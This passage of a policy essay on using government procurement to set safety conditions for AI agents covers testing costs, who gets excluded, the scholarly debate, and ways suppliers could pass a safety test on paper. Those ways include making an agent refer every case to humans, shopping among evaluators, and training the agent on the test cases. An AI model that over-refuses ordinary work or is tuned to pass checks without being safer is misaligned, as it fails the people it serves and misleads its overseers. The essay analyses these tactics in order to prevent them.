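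The supplier could also pass the test by making its agent overly cautious. An agent that refers every case to a human takes no unauthorized actions, but it also does no useful work. To prevent the distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, the evaluator should also count how many ordinary cases the agent completes. If agents that passed the test finished fewer ordinary cases than before, the condition would have made them more cautious but the service worse.

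#### When the condition would only select

If three of the four bidders already had failure rates below 1 percent, the condition could change only the fourth bidder's practice. The agency might still get a safer agent than if it had chosen the lowest bid, which would benefit people who apply for help, but it couldn't claim to have changed the industry.

To find out which suppliers improved their AI agents to meet a safety requirement, the government would need to test likely bidders' existing agents before announcing the pass mark. If it waited until the bids came in, it would see only the finished products. Few purchasing offices would have a reason to pay for the earlier test, so a research body or standards agency would probably have to run it.

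#### Who might be excluded

Suppose the evaluation costs $400,000, a minor expense for a large developer. A small company that adapts a developer's model for benefits work might be bidding on a $2 million job with an expected profit of $160,000, so it couldn't afford the test even if it were sure to win. The company couldn't rely on the developer's test result either, because the tools and instructions it adds can change how the model behaves.

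The agency could avoid much of this by paying for the test itself and testing only the bidder it would otherwise choose. If that bidder failed, the agency would test the next one. With four bidders, the agency would pay between $400,000 and $1.6 million, and no small company would pay for a test for a contract it didn't win. The award might take longer, though, and each bidder would still have to build an agent good enough to pass.

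#### How a supplier could pass on paper

If suppliers hire their own evaluators, they can keep trying until one gives them a pass. An agent that really takes unauthorized actions in 1.2 percent of cases would average 24 in a test of 2,000. By luck, it would have 20 or fewer about 24 percent of the time. If the supplier paid for four independent tests and submitted only the best result, its chance of passing would rise to

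1 − 0.76⁴ ≈ 67 percent

The report would be accurate but could still mislead the agency. The agency could prevent this by choosing the evaluator itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or by requiring suppliers to register every test before it starts.

A supplier could also train its agent on cases much like those in the test, so that it passes without becoming safer in other situations. To catch this, the evaluator would need to keep its cases secret and regularly write new ones. If agents scored much higher on familiar cases than on new ones, that would suggest they had been trained for the test. Similar scores on both would be evidence of real improvement.

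The supplier might also replace the model after the award. The agency could record a digital fingerprint of the tested version and require a new test for each replacement. Three replacements a year would add $1.2 million annually to the cost of the first test. An agency might then keep an old model to save money, just as FedRAMP's approval rules delayed changes to authorized cloud services. A shorter test for minor changes would reduce the cost, but someone would have to decide which changes were minor.

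Part of this condition is feasible, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluate each Claude model before approving it for operations, comparing its responses with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the evaluation. The results aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has ever rejected a model or whether a developer has improved one in order to pass.

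### What scholars disagree about

Scholars who favor governing AI through procurement often start from the lack of general legislation. Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese argue in *Procurement as AI Governance* (2021) that agencies can use contracts to demand transparency and accountability without waiting for new laws. In *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021), David Rubenstein sees the purchasing process as a chance for the government to examine a system before using it on the public, and as a way to make vendors compete on ethics as well as price.

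These arguments are strongest for AI that the government uses. An agency that tests a benefits system before buying it can protect applicants even if the supplier never changes its commercial product. It is less certain that government demand will change the wider market. The California green building rules had that effect where government was a major buyer and the standard was new. Standards for AI are also new, but the contract in the Anthropic case was a tiny part of the developer's revenue.

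Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger describe a different danger in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). When an agency buys a machine learning system as if it were office equipment, choices built into the system can become government policy without public debate or expert review. For example, the supplier of a tool that flags benefit fraud may decide how to balance missed fraud against false accusations, a decision that would normally belong to the agency. Mulligan and Bamberger propose bringing more expertise and public participation into procurement, so their criticism is partly a case for improving it.

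In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Albert Sanchez-Graells is more skeptical, calling the idea of regulating AI through procurement a "regulatory hallucination." He argues that public buyers often lack the technical skill to set meaningful requirements, so they fall back on standards that the industry has shaped. He adds that they are poor gatekeepers because they also want to use the technology. He would give the regulatory role to an independent authority.

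FedRAMP's record supports much of this criticism. Agencies used unauthorized services for years, and their need for GCC High contributed to its approval despite reviewers' doubts. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" also supports it, since the buyer was asking for fewer limits. An independent evaluator would help with the lack of skill and the conflict of interest, but it couldn't make an unwilling agency require a safeguard. A law could, and it could also bind suppliers that never sell to the government.

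Rubenstein's checkpoint and Sanchez-Graells's independent authority are compatible. A specialist body could test models and publish the results, and agencies could refuse to buy models that failed. The benefits agency in the example wouldn't need its own AI experts to write the test, and a supplier could use one result with many agencies. The United States divided the work similarly under FedRAMP, but the arrangement worked only to the extent that each agency was willing to follow it.
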